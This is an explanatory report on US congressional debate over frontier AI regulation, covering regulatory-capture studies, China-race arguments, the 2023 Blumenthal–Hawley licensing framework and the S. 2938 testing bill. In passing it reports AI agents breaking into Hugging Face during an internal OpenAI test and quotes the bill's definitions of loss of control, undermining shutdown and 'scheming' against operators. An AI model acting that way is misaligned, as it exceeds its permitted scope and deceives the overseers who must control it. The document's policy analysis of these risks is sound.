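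In 15 of the 17 interviews, the experts said companies influence policy through agenda-setting, steering officials towards some problems and solutions and away from others. In 13, they mentioned direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners. The sample was small and not random, and the interviews record what informed outsiders believed but don't measure how often lobbying changed a rule. They are still better evidence than the speeches at hearings, because the researchers sought out people with different ideological backgrounds and promised them anonymity.

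In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 ways in which companies or governments can weaken oversight, from lobbying to ignoring existing laws, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Of these articles, 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, and 25 came from a collection that researchers had shared among themselves. The most common argument in support of the companies' conduct, found in 16% of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. Like the interviews, this suggests that the industry's influence more often works against regulation than in favour of costly rules.

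The figures cannot show how common capture is, and Birhane and colleagues did not claim otherwise. The researchers had chosen the 25 shared articles in a way that made them likely to contain examples. The categories also left room for judgement. Two people read each article, and before discussing their answers, they had no mechanism in common for 35 of the 100 articles.

A third study examined what companies tell federal agencies in writing. When an agency proposes a rule or asks for information, anyone can usually send comments. One theory holds that companies win by overwhelming officials with more technical material than other groups can match. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested this theory on 2,664 substantial comments about 40 AI-related proposed rules and requests for information. The researchers used a language model to extract the sources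 each comment cited, and compared its results with a sample that people had labelled.

Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, after the researchers adjusted for the length of the comments. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture agencies through information. Their study did not cover private meetings, campaign donations, jobs for former officials, or what agencies did with the comments. Companies with easy access to officials may have less need to cite evidence in their comments.

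Together, the three studies give the claim about unaffordable rules less support than its prominence in Congress would suggest, but they do not refute it. All three examined a period without a federal licensing system for frontier models, when companies had more opportunities to oppose rules than to exploit them.

### Telling self-serving advice from sincere advice

A rule that benefits a company is not proof of regulatory capture. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter for this point, and Wei and colleagues include it in their definition of capture, which requires both an outcome against the public interest and industry influence that caused it. The cases that help show a company's motives are those where sincere fear and self-interest would lead it to give different advice.

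An incumbent that only wanted to keep out rivals would oppose exemptions for small companies. Altman asked for such exemptions and Anthropic supported a law that contained one, which is some evidence that they had other motives. That evidence is weak if the exempt companies were never likely to challenge OpenAI or Anthropic at the frontier. Support for terms that a serious competitor or an open-weight developer could meet would be stronger evidence.

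It also matters whether a rule would make the company change its own behaviour. A former congressional staff member told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while competitors have to catch up. A company that already publishes its safety procedures and asks for a law requiring publication fits this description. Amodei's June 2026 proposal fits it less well, because it would let the government block Anthropic's own models.

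Private records would be the most telling evidence. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Proposed amendments, notes of meetings with officials and the positions of trade associations would show whether a company defended its public request once there was a real bill to consider. It would also help to know whether the company kept its position after the rule became expensive for it.

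The same tests apply to the accusers. Investors in start-ups can profit when there are no rules, and Wei and colleagues question whether some accusations of capture are sincere, citing statements by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and others. If critics mainly want to protect start-ups, a well-designed exemption should satisfy them. Sacks made his accusation after California adopted SB 53 with its revenue threshold, although he was objecting to state regulation in general, not only to that law.

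## Lawmakers who doubted that new rules were the answer

A lawmaker could believe that Altman and Amodei were sincere and still turn down their request. Some thought that federal rules would help China overtake the United States. Others thought that existing laws were enough, that Congress knew too little to write good rules, or that present harms deserved attention before possible catastrophes. President Trump went further and denied that AI posed any risk of catastrophe.

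### Losing the lead to China

Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, responded to Amodei's September 2026 essay by warning on CNN that China would "overlap" the United States if the government began to regulate AI (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). He wanted to "resist Congress jumping in" with an emergency moratorium (Phifer, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, 2026).

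The reasoning applies even to people who fear AI. American rules would slow American companies but not Chinese ones. If Chinese companies then took the lead, the most powerful models would be built where Congress has no authority, and Americans would lose a military and economic advantage without becoming any safer.

Several Texas Republicans had a similar view. In the opinion article *Trump sees the China threat* (2026), Representative Babin argued that the race depended on smart policy, not government control. *U.S. should err on the side of AI innovation, U.S. Rep. says* (Foxhall and Dey, 2026) reported that his colleague Jodey Arrington said he would err on the side of innovation, while a former chief executive of the jobs website Indeed called the argument about beating China false. Ted Cruz wanted the country to lead through free markets, free speech and economic freedom, as Bolt reported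 in *Ted Cruz* (2026). But Cruz did not oppose every rule. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that in late September he said he wanted to advance a bipartisan AI safety bill and was frustrated that talks had stalled.

Johnson, too, supported some safeguards. On 15 September he called for independent auditors and transparency from developers, though he also said that the companies could regulate themselves and that the country would lose its edge under a moratorium, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). He rejected a transnational regulator but thought Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, should make commitments to each other.

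John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, thought Congress could guard against the most serious threats without "in any way harming our ability to stay ahead", according to *Companies warn AI needs to be reined in* (2026). Thune and Johnson were partly talking about different policies. The argument about China is much stronger against the pause Sanders wanted, which would stop development, than against the tests Altman had requested in 2023, which might only delay a release.

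Senators discussed the question on 30 September, at a hearing on rogue AI agents before a Homeland Security subcommittee that Hawley chaired. Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation to testify. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the debate began after Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that companies could put AI systems in charge of building their successors.

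Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down could hurt the United States if China did not accept similar limits. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wanted stronger safeguards but no halt to development. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," she said. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, questioned what both had said about China. He asked why a government that severely restricted the internet and social media would let rogue agents "go crazy" in an economy and society it tightly controlled.

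The three senators' disagreement crossed party lines. Peters, a Democrat, and Ernst, a Republican, both worried about the United States acting alone, while Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that it would be alone. All three could have supported a testing law that did not slow American companies much.

Gallego's point has some support. Coons told the 2023 hearing that China insisted on AI that reinforced the Communist Party's core values, so Beijing was already willing to constrain its developers for political reasons. But a government can censor a chatbot strictly and still let the company behind it build dangerous agents. In a 14 September post, according to the text Solender linked to, Trump claimed that Xi had just announced that China would do "absolutely nothing" to stand in AI's way. The best evidence would be what Chinese rules require of frontier developers, and whether those rules have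 led any developer to delay or withhold a model.

It would also help to measure how much time American testing rules add to the testing companies already do before a release. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it. If a law required much the same tests, the extra delay could be close to zero.

Delaying releases also reduces a lead less than slowing research does. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and a testing rule holds back every release by two months. Their lead in public releases would fall to seven months and stay there if both countries kept advancing at the same speed. If the rule instead slowed American research by 10%, the lead would shrink by about 1.2 months a year and disappear after seven and a half years. These numbers are invented, but they show why researchers would need to track the pace of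 development inside companies as well as release dates.

An agreement with China that limited both countries would also weaken the argument. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and 16 colleagues asked Trump to negotiate one with Xi on the development, testing and use of frontier models, according to the committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. This reply works only if each country can check that the other is complying.

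### Existing laws and rules for uses

IBM gave Congress a different reason to avoid a licensing agency. It preferred rules for particular uses of AI, an approach Montgomery called "precision regulation" at the 2023 hearing. The law would define high-risk uses and apply the strictest rules to them. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with AI and, for high-risk uses, test for bias and assess other effects on the public.

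Under such a system, a bank that used a model to decide on loans would face strict rules, while a shop that used the same model to write advertisements would face few. Montgomery also argued that relying on existing regulators would be quicker, because they could act on current risks without waiting for a debate over a new agency.

Some senators liked parts of this. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, reminded colleagues that AI was already in smartphone features such as autocorrect, and did not want rules to cover only chatbots. When Altman suggested labels for AI-generated images, Hirono said Congress did not need a licensing scheme for that.

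But Coons said existing regulators lacked money and many of the legal powers they would need, and Montgomery agreed. Graham could not understand how IBM could oppose an agency for what might be the most transformative technology ever. Hirono observed that the same tool could write a joke or help with election fraud, so she did not see how a rule based on uses would separate the two. Booker compared AI to cars, which several specialised federal agencies oversee, and Montgomery accepted that she could imagine a need for something similar, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. By then, IBM's position amounted to starting with existing regulators rather than relying on them alone.

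The Hugging Face break-in exposed a larger gap in the idea of regulating only high-risk uses. OpenAI's agents caused the harm during an internal test, before any bank, hospital or other customer had put them to such a use, so a law limited to those uses would probably not have applied. A law that covered the break-in would have had to regulate how OpenAI tested the agents, which is much closer to regulating the model.

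Existing law may still apply after an incident. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, seeking a court order against further intrusions. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", Liu reported. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told Hawley's subcommittee that negligence law and other existing laws might cover such incidents. He still wanted new legislation, partly because criminal laws traditionally require proof of a person's intent, which is hard to provide when an AI agent acts on its own.

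### A slow Congress and a fast technology

Durbin, who was struck by the companies' request for regulation at the 2023 hearing, had opened that hearing with a warning about how Congress handles innovation and rapid change. "We're not designed for that," he said. He described the Senate's purpose as slowing things down, looking harder and not reacting to public sentiment. Courthouse News' *Senate grills leader at ChatGPT outfit on risks of AI proliferation* presented this as advice to go slowly. In the full transcript it sounds more like a worry, because Durbin also said the government would have to "scramble to keep up" and later doubted that Congress would respond quickly or expertly enough.

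Kennedy took the danger from AI seriously but was more worried about what Congress might do. He asked the witnesses to assume that ignorant lawmakers could damage the technology, and also that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use it to kill everyone.

Mistakes in a law can last a long time because Congress is slow and must vote again to correct them. Expert advice may not prevent such mistakes. Marcus told senators in 2023 that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as broadly capable as a person, might be 50 years away. At the September 2026 hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, said companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. These are different milestones, but a law that assumed Marcus's timetable could have been badly out of date within three years.

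The same example is also an argument against waiting. If expert opinion changes that quickly, Congress may never understand the technology well enough to write a lasting law. Graham's licensing agency was meant to avoid this problem.

Johnson, by contrast, preferred the companies to take the lead and said they could stop their work at any time, though he would recall the House for a vote "if we had a solution", Phifer reported. He said that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the people developing AI and that the companies had not agreed on what the guardrails should be. On 29 September, shortly before joining a White House meeting with AI executives, he said he hoped the guardrails would be voluntary, according to Political Wire's *Mike Johnson Hopes AI Guardrails Are ‘Voluntary’* (2026). The meeting produced a voluntary accord.

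Any one company can stop, but it may lose to its rivals if it stops alone, which is why the executives had asked for government help. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, saw the chief executives' own support for slowing down as a reason for Congress to act at once. Johnson was right that the companies disagreed about details, but Congress often legislates without an industry's consensus, and waiting for consensus would give each company a veto.

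Some rules would also help Congress learn. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on Hawley's subcommittee, worried that policymakers did not know how many incidents AI agents had caused, because companies might never disclose many of them. Congress could require companies to report incidents without first knowing how to make a model safe. Caution is therefore a stronger argument against detailed technical standards than against rules that provide information.

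### Harms that had already begun

Much of the 2023 hearing was about harms that were already happening or expected soon. Blumenthal listed housing discrimination, the harassment of women and impersonation fraud, and said his biggest nightmare was the loss of millions of jobs. He quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman may have been thinking of employment. Marcus interrupted the discussion of jobs to say that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had not yet said what was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would cause significant harm to the world, without describing a particular catastrophe.

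Blackburn had asked ChatGPT for a song in the style of the country singer Garth Brooks, and wanted to know how OpenAI would pay artists. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, said ChatGPT had written a post directing voters to a made-up polling place. Ossoff warned Altman that senators would judge him harshly if his products harmed children.

These senators' concerns support a case for dealing with present harms before catastrophic risks, though none of them argued for that order. Victims of present harms can testify, and lawmakers can check whether a remedy works, neither of which is possible for a disaster that has not happened. Congress also has limited time, and a long debate about losing control of AI could take attention away from a bill to protect children or musicians.

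Those who would put catastrophe first can reply that some damage cannot be repaired. A 1% chance of harming 100 million people means one million people harmed in expectation, ten times as many as a certain harm to 100,000. But that comparison depends on the 1% figure, and nobody can measure such a probability reliably.

Congress can often address present and future harms together. Tests before release, for example, can look for both dangerous advice to children and help with biological weapons. The difference between present and future harm had also become less clear by 2026. At Hawley's hearing, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI system guided the attacker and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had taken the ordinary precaution of changing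 its default login details. But Gaudette said that many smaller American utilities lacked the staff and money to monitor their networks.

### Trump's "hoax" and the capture argument

On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, Trump wrote on social media that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX". According to the Associated Press report *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (ABC News, 2026), he said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He repeated the message that day in a phone call to Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who put him on speakerphone for an audience of technology executives and investors.

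Trump compared the warnings to the Russia investigation and his impeachments, but those comparisons don't address what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. He also said his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which implies that an AI company may sometimes need restraining, even if Trump preferred to do it himself.

Trump also found the executives' request strange, and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that, if strongly implemented, would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Vance, who made the opposite argument, regulatory capture, distrusted the executives because he thought the rules would make them richer. Both men had a reason to refuse, but their reasons cannot both be right about the same rule and the same company.

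Trump's premise makes the warnings more credible, because executives who ask for rules that could ruin them are speaking against their own interest. Trump instead questioned their business judgement and blamed a conspiracy.

Sacks's account fit more easily with the capture argument. Basu (2026) wrote in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season and to the growing threat from open-source AI. On that view, the leading companies had a commercial reason to frighten people, because strict rules might hold back free competitors.

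Trump's condition that the rules be "strongly implemented" makes the two arguments compatible if executives ask for strict rules in public but expect Congress to pass mild ones that their companies could easily afford. Stocks slipped on the morning of Trump's posts because investors feared that a slower build-out of AI would reduce demand for chips and data-centre materials. That is weak evidence that testing or audits would bankrupt Anthropic or OpenAI.

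## The Blumenthal–Hawley licensing framework and the bill that followed

On 8 September 2023, less than four months after Altman's testimony, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework centred on licensing. Blumenthal called it the "first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for enforceable protections, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. Two years later, they introduced a bill that kept the framework's testing provisions but dropped licensing.

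### The five parts of the framework

The text from Senator Blumenthal's office would require developers to register with an independent oversight body if they make sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would need programmes for managing risks, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting harmful incidents.

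The senators used "register" and "licence" side by side without explaining whether the oversight body could turn down a company that had all these programmes in place. They also gave no threshold for a "sophisticated" model, but their example was GPT-4, which OpenAI was already selling. This went further than Altman, who had told Hirono that he wanted licences for much more powerful future systems.

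The oversight body could audit companies that applied for licences, and it might share its enforcement powers with state attorneys general, an office both senators had held. It would also track AI's effects on employment. Hawley had complained in May that agencies usually end up serving the companies they regulate, and the framework included strict conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff. Such rules can stop an official from licensing a company and joining it soon afterwards, but they do little about officials having to rely on the companies for technical knowledge.

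The other four parts were broader. Victims would be able to sue AI companies for harm. Export controls and sanctions would keep advanced models and chips from China, Russia and other adversaries, and from countries that grossly violate human rights. Developers would have to disclose essential information about their models' training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, and give independent researchers the data needed to evaluate performance. People would have a right to know when they were dealing with AI, and a public database would list serious incidents.

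To protect consumers, companies that used AI in high-risk situations would have to install "safety brakes", such as telling people when AI was making a decision about them and giving them a right to human review. Brad Smith of Microsoft used the same phrase for emergency controls on critical infrastructure. The framework also called for consumer control over personal data and strict limits on generative AI involving children.

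At the September hearing, Blumenthal said he could link the framework's proposals to comments by Altman and other witnesses, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. Some of those witnesses were not executives. Digital Watch's *US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023) reports that Amodei testified in July alongside two academic AI researchers, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. The table compares the framework with what executives had requested by then.

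| Part of the framework | What executives had asked for | What the senators added against company interests |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing and oversight | Licensing or registration above a capability threshold, testing and outside audits (Altman); testing and auditing of new models (Amodei) | Coverage of models already on sale, such as GPT-4; possible enforcement by state attorneys general; conflict-of-interest rules |
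| Legal accountability | Clearer laws, in general terms (Altman) | A right for victims to sue |
| Export controls | A secure supply chain for advanced chips and models (Amodei) | Sanctions and limits on sales that would cost chipmakers and cloud companies customers |
| Transparency | Publication of test results (Altman); notice to people dealing with AI (Montgomery) | Disclosure about training data; access for independent researchers; a public incident database |
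| Consumers and children | Bias tests and impact assessments for high-risk uses (Montgomery) | Human review of decisions; consumer control over personal data; strict limits on products for children |

Disclosure about training data could have been among the most expensive additions for AI companies, because it would have given musicians and publishers who suspected a company of copying their work better evidence for a lawsuit. Altman had avoided committing himself when Blackburn raised the subject in May.

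### The hearing of 12 September 2023

Blumenthal opened the hearing four days later by saying that "there will be regulation" and that the only question was how soon and what kind. He hoped for legislation by the end of the year. Three witnesses responded to the framework: Smith, Boston University law professor Woodrow Hartzog, and William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia.

Smith supported the framework without major reservations, calling it "a strong and positive step" in his written testimony, Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023). He told the senators that licensing was essential for the most advanced models and the riskiest uses, but that a single agency could not handle everything. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, should in his view still approve drugs but would need to learn how to assess AI.

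Ossoff pressed Smith on details the framework had left open, including whether a company would need the licence to train a model, sell access to it or use it in a product. Smith answered that it should mostly be a licence to deploy, and compared it to the certificate Boeing needs before an airline can fly a new plane. He said a future "GPT-12" would have to be certified as safe before release, and developers might also have to tell the authority when a large training run began and ended.

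Smith wanted the licensing system to build on industry standards so that the government wouldn't slow everything down. That would have given companies like Microsoft a large part in setting the requirements they had to meet. He also warned against making licences so hard to get that only a few big companies could obtain them.

Hawley was less interested in future licences than in Microsoft's existing chatbot, which children could use from about age 13. He asked Smith to raise the limit to 18. Smith declined to commit, saying that an eighth-grader might use such a tool to learn algebra and that Microsoft could fix faults within hours or days. Hawley replied that he did not want children to be the company's "guinea pig". Smith said he was not asking for trust, because the framework contained a licensing obligation. Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed yet. Just Security's *U.S.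 Senate AI Hearings Highlight Increased Need for Regulation* described him as unconvinced by Smith's assurances.

Smith's endorsement was more specific than Altman's call for rules in May because Smith backed a written plan that included lawsuits and state enforcement. But the exchange showed that Microsoft would not have to change anything until Congress passed a law.

Hartzog thought many popular proposals were only "half measures", meaning necessary but insufficient steps that create an illusion of progress while leaving companies' business models and financial incentives intact. His main examples were transparency, efforts to reduce bias, and ethical principles. He added that companies could turn audits, assessments and certifications into box-checking exercises. *Against AI Half Measures*, by Hartzog, Richards and colleagues, also lists "empowering people" among the approaches that are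 vital but insufficient.

Much of the framework relied on tools of this kind. Licences depended on testing and risk management programmes, and the transparency rules required disclosure. Hartzog wanted Congress to go further by regulating how companies design AI systems. He also called for duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality, and a complete ban on practices such as emotion recognition, predictive policing and biometric surveillance in public places.

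Hartzog and the senators differed most clearly on facial recognition. The senators had used it as an example of a technology that needed a licence. Hartzog considered it fundamentally dangerous and had argued for an outright ban, because licensing implies that a system should exist if its maker takes enough care. He still praised the framework for using many different tools, and its provisions on lawsuits and on prohibiting particular harms partly matched what he wanted.

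Smith and Blumenthal both said that they, like Hartzog, opposed half measures. Hirono was not sure what that meant for a technology with uses in almost any activity, and Smith conceded that someone would have to define a full measure. Their agreement with Hartzog was partly just a shared slogan, since Microsoft had not endorsed his proposed bans.

Dally was the most sceptical witness about catastrophic risk, and called uncontrollable artificial general intelligence "science fiction". An AI model takes an input and produces an output, he said, so it cannot cause harm unless someone connects that output to something harmful. For critical uses, he proposed keeping a person between the model's output and whatever it controls. This assumes that developers know everything their model can reach, which they did not in the Hugging Face break-in of 2026.

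Kennedy had shown interest in Altman's answers in May, but he was not ready for a licensing law. He said the Senate was "not nearly ready" to write a bill that looked as if somebody had designed it on purpose, and that it was more likely to take "baby steps". He and Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, had a much smaller bill that would give consumers the right to know when a "robot" had generated content and who owned it.

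### Open models and unclear thresholds

A licence to deploy would be hardest on open-weight developers, who cannot withdraw copies after losing permission. Dally made several arguments at the hearing that open-source developers could use, though he spoke for a company that sells chips to many kinds of AI developer. He said that AI algorithms were already widely available, that even a very large model's parameters would fit on a large USB drive, and that people who could not create models in the United States would create them elsewhere. He thought the government could regulate how companies used and deployed models, but would struggle to regulate their creation. He also wanted academics and entrepreneurs to be able to release models without "huge barriers".

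Smith told Ossoff that a small open-source model could also be dangerous. He imagined an academic using few chips and little data to build one that did only four things well. If one of those things was helping to create a virus that could spread around the world, the model would need controls even though it was far from the frontier. Smith suggested building safeguards into the data centres where people run open models.

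Ossoff asked how anyone could police a dangerous model loaded onto a device with no internet connection. Hartzog agreed that there were limits to what the government could know, and feared that trying to track every model would require unprecedented surveillance. Smith compared the problem to money laundering, where rules requiring banks to know their customers have done a lot of good, although they do not stop every criminal. The comparison works best for companies that rent out computing power, because they have customers to check, and much less well for people who already have a copy of a model.

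Policy analysts were more concerned about the missing definitions. CSET, a technology and security research centre at Georgetown University, was open to licensing but said policymakers first had to define the safety, responsibility and harm issues that companies were supposed to address. It proposed starting with records of past AI incidents. Without such definitions, an official might refuse a licence for reasons developers could not have predicted, or grant one without testing for the relevant danger.

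The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argued in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* that risk management had to be mandatory when nobody knew what future models could do. But it agreed that a bill would need specific criteria for which systems required a licence, and proposed numerical thresholds that the oversight body could adjust as it learned more. This answers the complaint about vagueness well, but it would let the oversight body expand its own reach.

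Even supporters disagreed on what the licence should cover. The Fashion Law's *As Governments Focus on AI, U.S. Senators Introduce Bipartisan Framework* reported that Daniel Colson, the director of the Institute for AI Policy, praised licensing requirements for both training and deployment. Smith wanted a licence mostly for deployment. Under Smith's version, a company could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run and then be refused permission to sell the model, whereas Colson's could require permission before the training began. Training licences would also address dangers that arise inside the company before release, which deployment licences would miss.

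### No bill for the whole framework

The senators seem never to have introduced the whole framework as a bill. Blumenthal told a Connecticut newspaper that he hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of 2023, and CSET noted news reports that a bill was coming. A year after the announcement, the entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still contained only the original outline, which Congress had not enacted.

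Separate bills covered some of the framework's subjects. On the day of the September hearing, Klobuchar and Hawley, with Coons and the Maine Republican Susan Collins, introduced a bill to ban deceptive AI-generated content in elections, one of the harms the framework had listed. In July 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill on data rights and the use of copyrighted works to train AI, according to a copy of their press release at Capitol Releases.

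Splitting up the framework made some political sense, because a senator who wanted to ban election deepfakes might not want a new federal agency. But the licence had linked the framework's safety duties, and with the licence left out, nobody had yet turned Altman's central request into legal text.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal returned to frontier models on 29 September 2025, when they introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938; U.S. Senate, 2025), which went to the Commerce Committee. The bill would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing programme within 90 days and developers of advanced systems to take part.

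The bill defines an "advanced" system as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each completing a thousand trillion operations a second, would need about 116 days to reach that number. This definition is much clearer than "sophisticated" in the 2023 framework, but like other thresholds based on computing power, it would go out of date as developers found more efficient methods. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. That would prevent the department from extending its authority to small developers on its own, but the threshold would need frequent updates and Congress acts slowly.

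The programme would collect data on how likely each system was to cause an "adverse AI incident". The definition covers:

- loss of control
- a risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group could use the system as a weapon
- a threat to critical infrastructure
- a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets
- "scheming", which means deceiving the people who design or operate the system, for example by hiding what it can do
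- an attempt at any of these

The bill defines loss of control very broadly. The definition includes a system that acts contrary to its instructions, goes beyond its intended scope, pursues unintended goals or undermines attempts to shut it down, even if people can still stop it. OpenAI's agents clearly met this definition when they broke into Hugging Face, but a chatbot that wrote three paragraphs when its user asked for one might also meet it. The broad definition would do limited damage, because an incident would not lead to a fine or withdrawal of the model. Testers would still have to separate trivial failures from dangerous ones for their statistics to be useful.

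### What a developer would have to do

Suppose a company is planning a training run that will take its next model past the threshold. S. 2938 would affect it in roughly this order:

1. The company becomes a covered developer when it takes steps to start the training run, so its duties begin well before release.
2. It has to participate in the Energy Department's programme. If the department asks, it must provide the model's code, training data and weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), along with details of its design and training.
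3. Government testers try to make the model misbehave, using methods at least as good as those that real attackers are likely to use. Independent assessors may also test it where this is feasible.
4. The company receives a formal report on the risks and safety measures that the testers have identified.
5. It can release the model as long as it has participated and supplied the information. If it releases the model without complying, it faces a fine of at least $1 million a day.

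The bill does not set a pass mark or explicitly empower the energy secretary to block a model that performs badly. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) described a system of "testing and approval", but the bill requires compliance with the programme, not approval of the results. *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, in Biometric Update, reported that developers would have to submit models for testing before release. That was probably the intention, though the bill does not specify when the tests must finish. The energy department might fill the gap by defining what it means to "participate". A later Senate bill, the MONITOR Act, would require approval.

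The fine comes to at least $365 million a year, or 3.65% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue. A very profitable developer might afford that, but the bill sets no maximum. A company with $50 million in annual revenue would owe a full year's revenue within 50 days.

The bill could cover small companies that never train a frontier model, because it applies to anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system and has no exemption based on revenue. A start-up that downloaded a model above the threshold and adapted it for hospitals might have to join the programme, depending on how officials interpreted "substantially". Releasing an open-source model also counts as deployment, but its developer could release it after complying with the bill. That requirement is easier to meet than a licence that depended on being able to withdraw the model later.

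The bill also gives no separate starting date for developers' duties, and PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, takes them to apply on enactment. But the Energy Department would have up to 90 days to create the programme that developers would have to join. A company that released a model in the meantime could not be sure whether it was breaking the law.

### From permission to evidence

The 2023 framework, which centred on licensing, would have set up a permanent regulator first and left it to work out the details. Under S. 2938, the government would collect evidence for up to seven years and use it to determine what kind of regulator was needed. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, and update it every year. The plan would recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, propose ways to monitor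 the hardware used for AI, and consider whether a new agency was needed.

Testing models first addresses some of the doubts raised in 2023. Kennedy had said senators knew too little to design a law, and CSET had wanted definitions before licences. A year of tests would help with both. But if the department took all 90 days to start, it would have only 270 left to test models, analyse the results and design a permanent system. Congress could also ignore the department's plan.

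The bill is weaker than the framework in several other ways. The framework called for an independent body, whereas the bill's programme would sit in the Energy Department and answer to the president through a cabinet secretary. The bill has no rules on staff conflicts of interest, no right to sue and no protections specifically for children. The framework would also have made incident reporting a condition of the licence, but the bill does not require developers to report incidents.

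Blumenthal said that the bill would provide "the public with the information necessary" to benefit from AI and avoid its pitfalls. But the testing would be classified, the reports would go to developers, the plans would go to Congress, and the bill does not require the department to publish any of this. Secrecy is reasonable for a method of building a weapon but harder to justify for a finding about labour markets or civil liberties.

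S. 2938 goes much further than the framework did by requiring the programme to develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, including "potential nationalization". The government could also demand a model's weights, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. A thief who copied them from a government computer could run the model without its developer's safeguards, so the programme would need very strong security. The Energy Department has long experience with secret work from overseeing the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, but collecting several companies' models in one place would still create an attractive target.

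Hawley made a modest case for the bill in September 2026. He said the Trump administration was already doing some of this testing informally and he wanted "a little more process around it" to make sure it continued, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). This is probably the strongest argument for the bill, because a company can leave a voluntary programme when a test becomes inconvenient, and a new administration can close it.

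People who wanted stricter rules could object that the bill required testing but set no safety standard that models had to meet. If testers found that a model regularly deceived its operators, the developer could still release it. On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and other groups wrote to the Senate's leaders to ask for mandatory, independent evaluations and binding government safety standards. S. 2938 would meet much of the first request but, at least initially, none of the second.

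### The senators' letter of September 2026

S. 2938 gained only one sponsor in almost a year, Blackburn, who joined on 19 March 2026, according to PolicyRisk. Then the Hugging Face break-in and the warnings from Anthropic staff gave Hawley and Blumenthal a new reason to press for a vote. In a mid-September letter to congressional leaders, they argued that the attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any remaining doubt about the damage such agents could do. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote, as Solender reported.

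The break-in supported the letter's argument for testing more than its argument for this bill. The bill defines deployment as giving people outside the company access to a system, so its bar on deployment would not have applied to OpenAI's internal test. Government testers might have discovered the agents' behaviour earlier, since developers must participate from training onward, but they could not have ordered OpenAI to change how it ran its own experiments.

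Congressional leaders were not enthusiastic. Thune was working with Klobuchar on a different AI bill, which he considered the "right approach". Roll Call reported that John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Senate Republican, saw no solution ready for a vote and pointed to other priorities. Johnson signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess that ran past the November elections.

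Rank-and-file senators also expected little progress. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found no timetable for a vote on Hawley's bill or two others. Kennedy thought passing an AI bill would be "impossible" before the elections and probably also in the weeks after them, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). He planned to seek unanimous consent for a narrower bill of his own.

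At Hawley's 30 September hearing on rogue agents, Blumenthal was still asking colleagues to support S. 2938. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that Hawley was by then also promoting a forthcoming bill to make companies liable for reckless design. S. 2938 had not become law by 6 December, less than a month before it was due to lapse.

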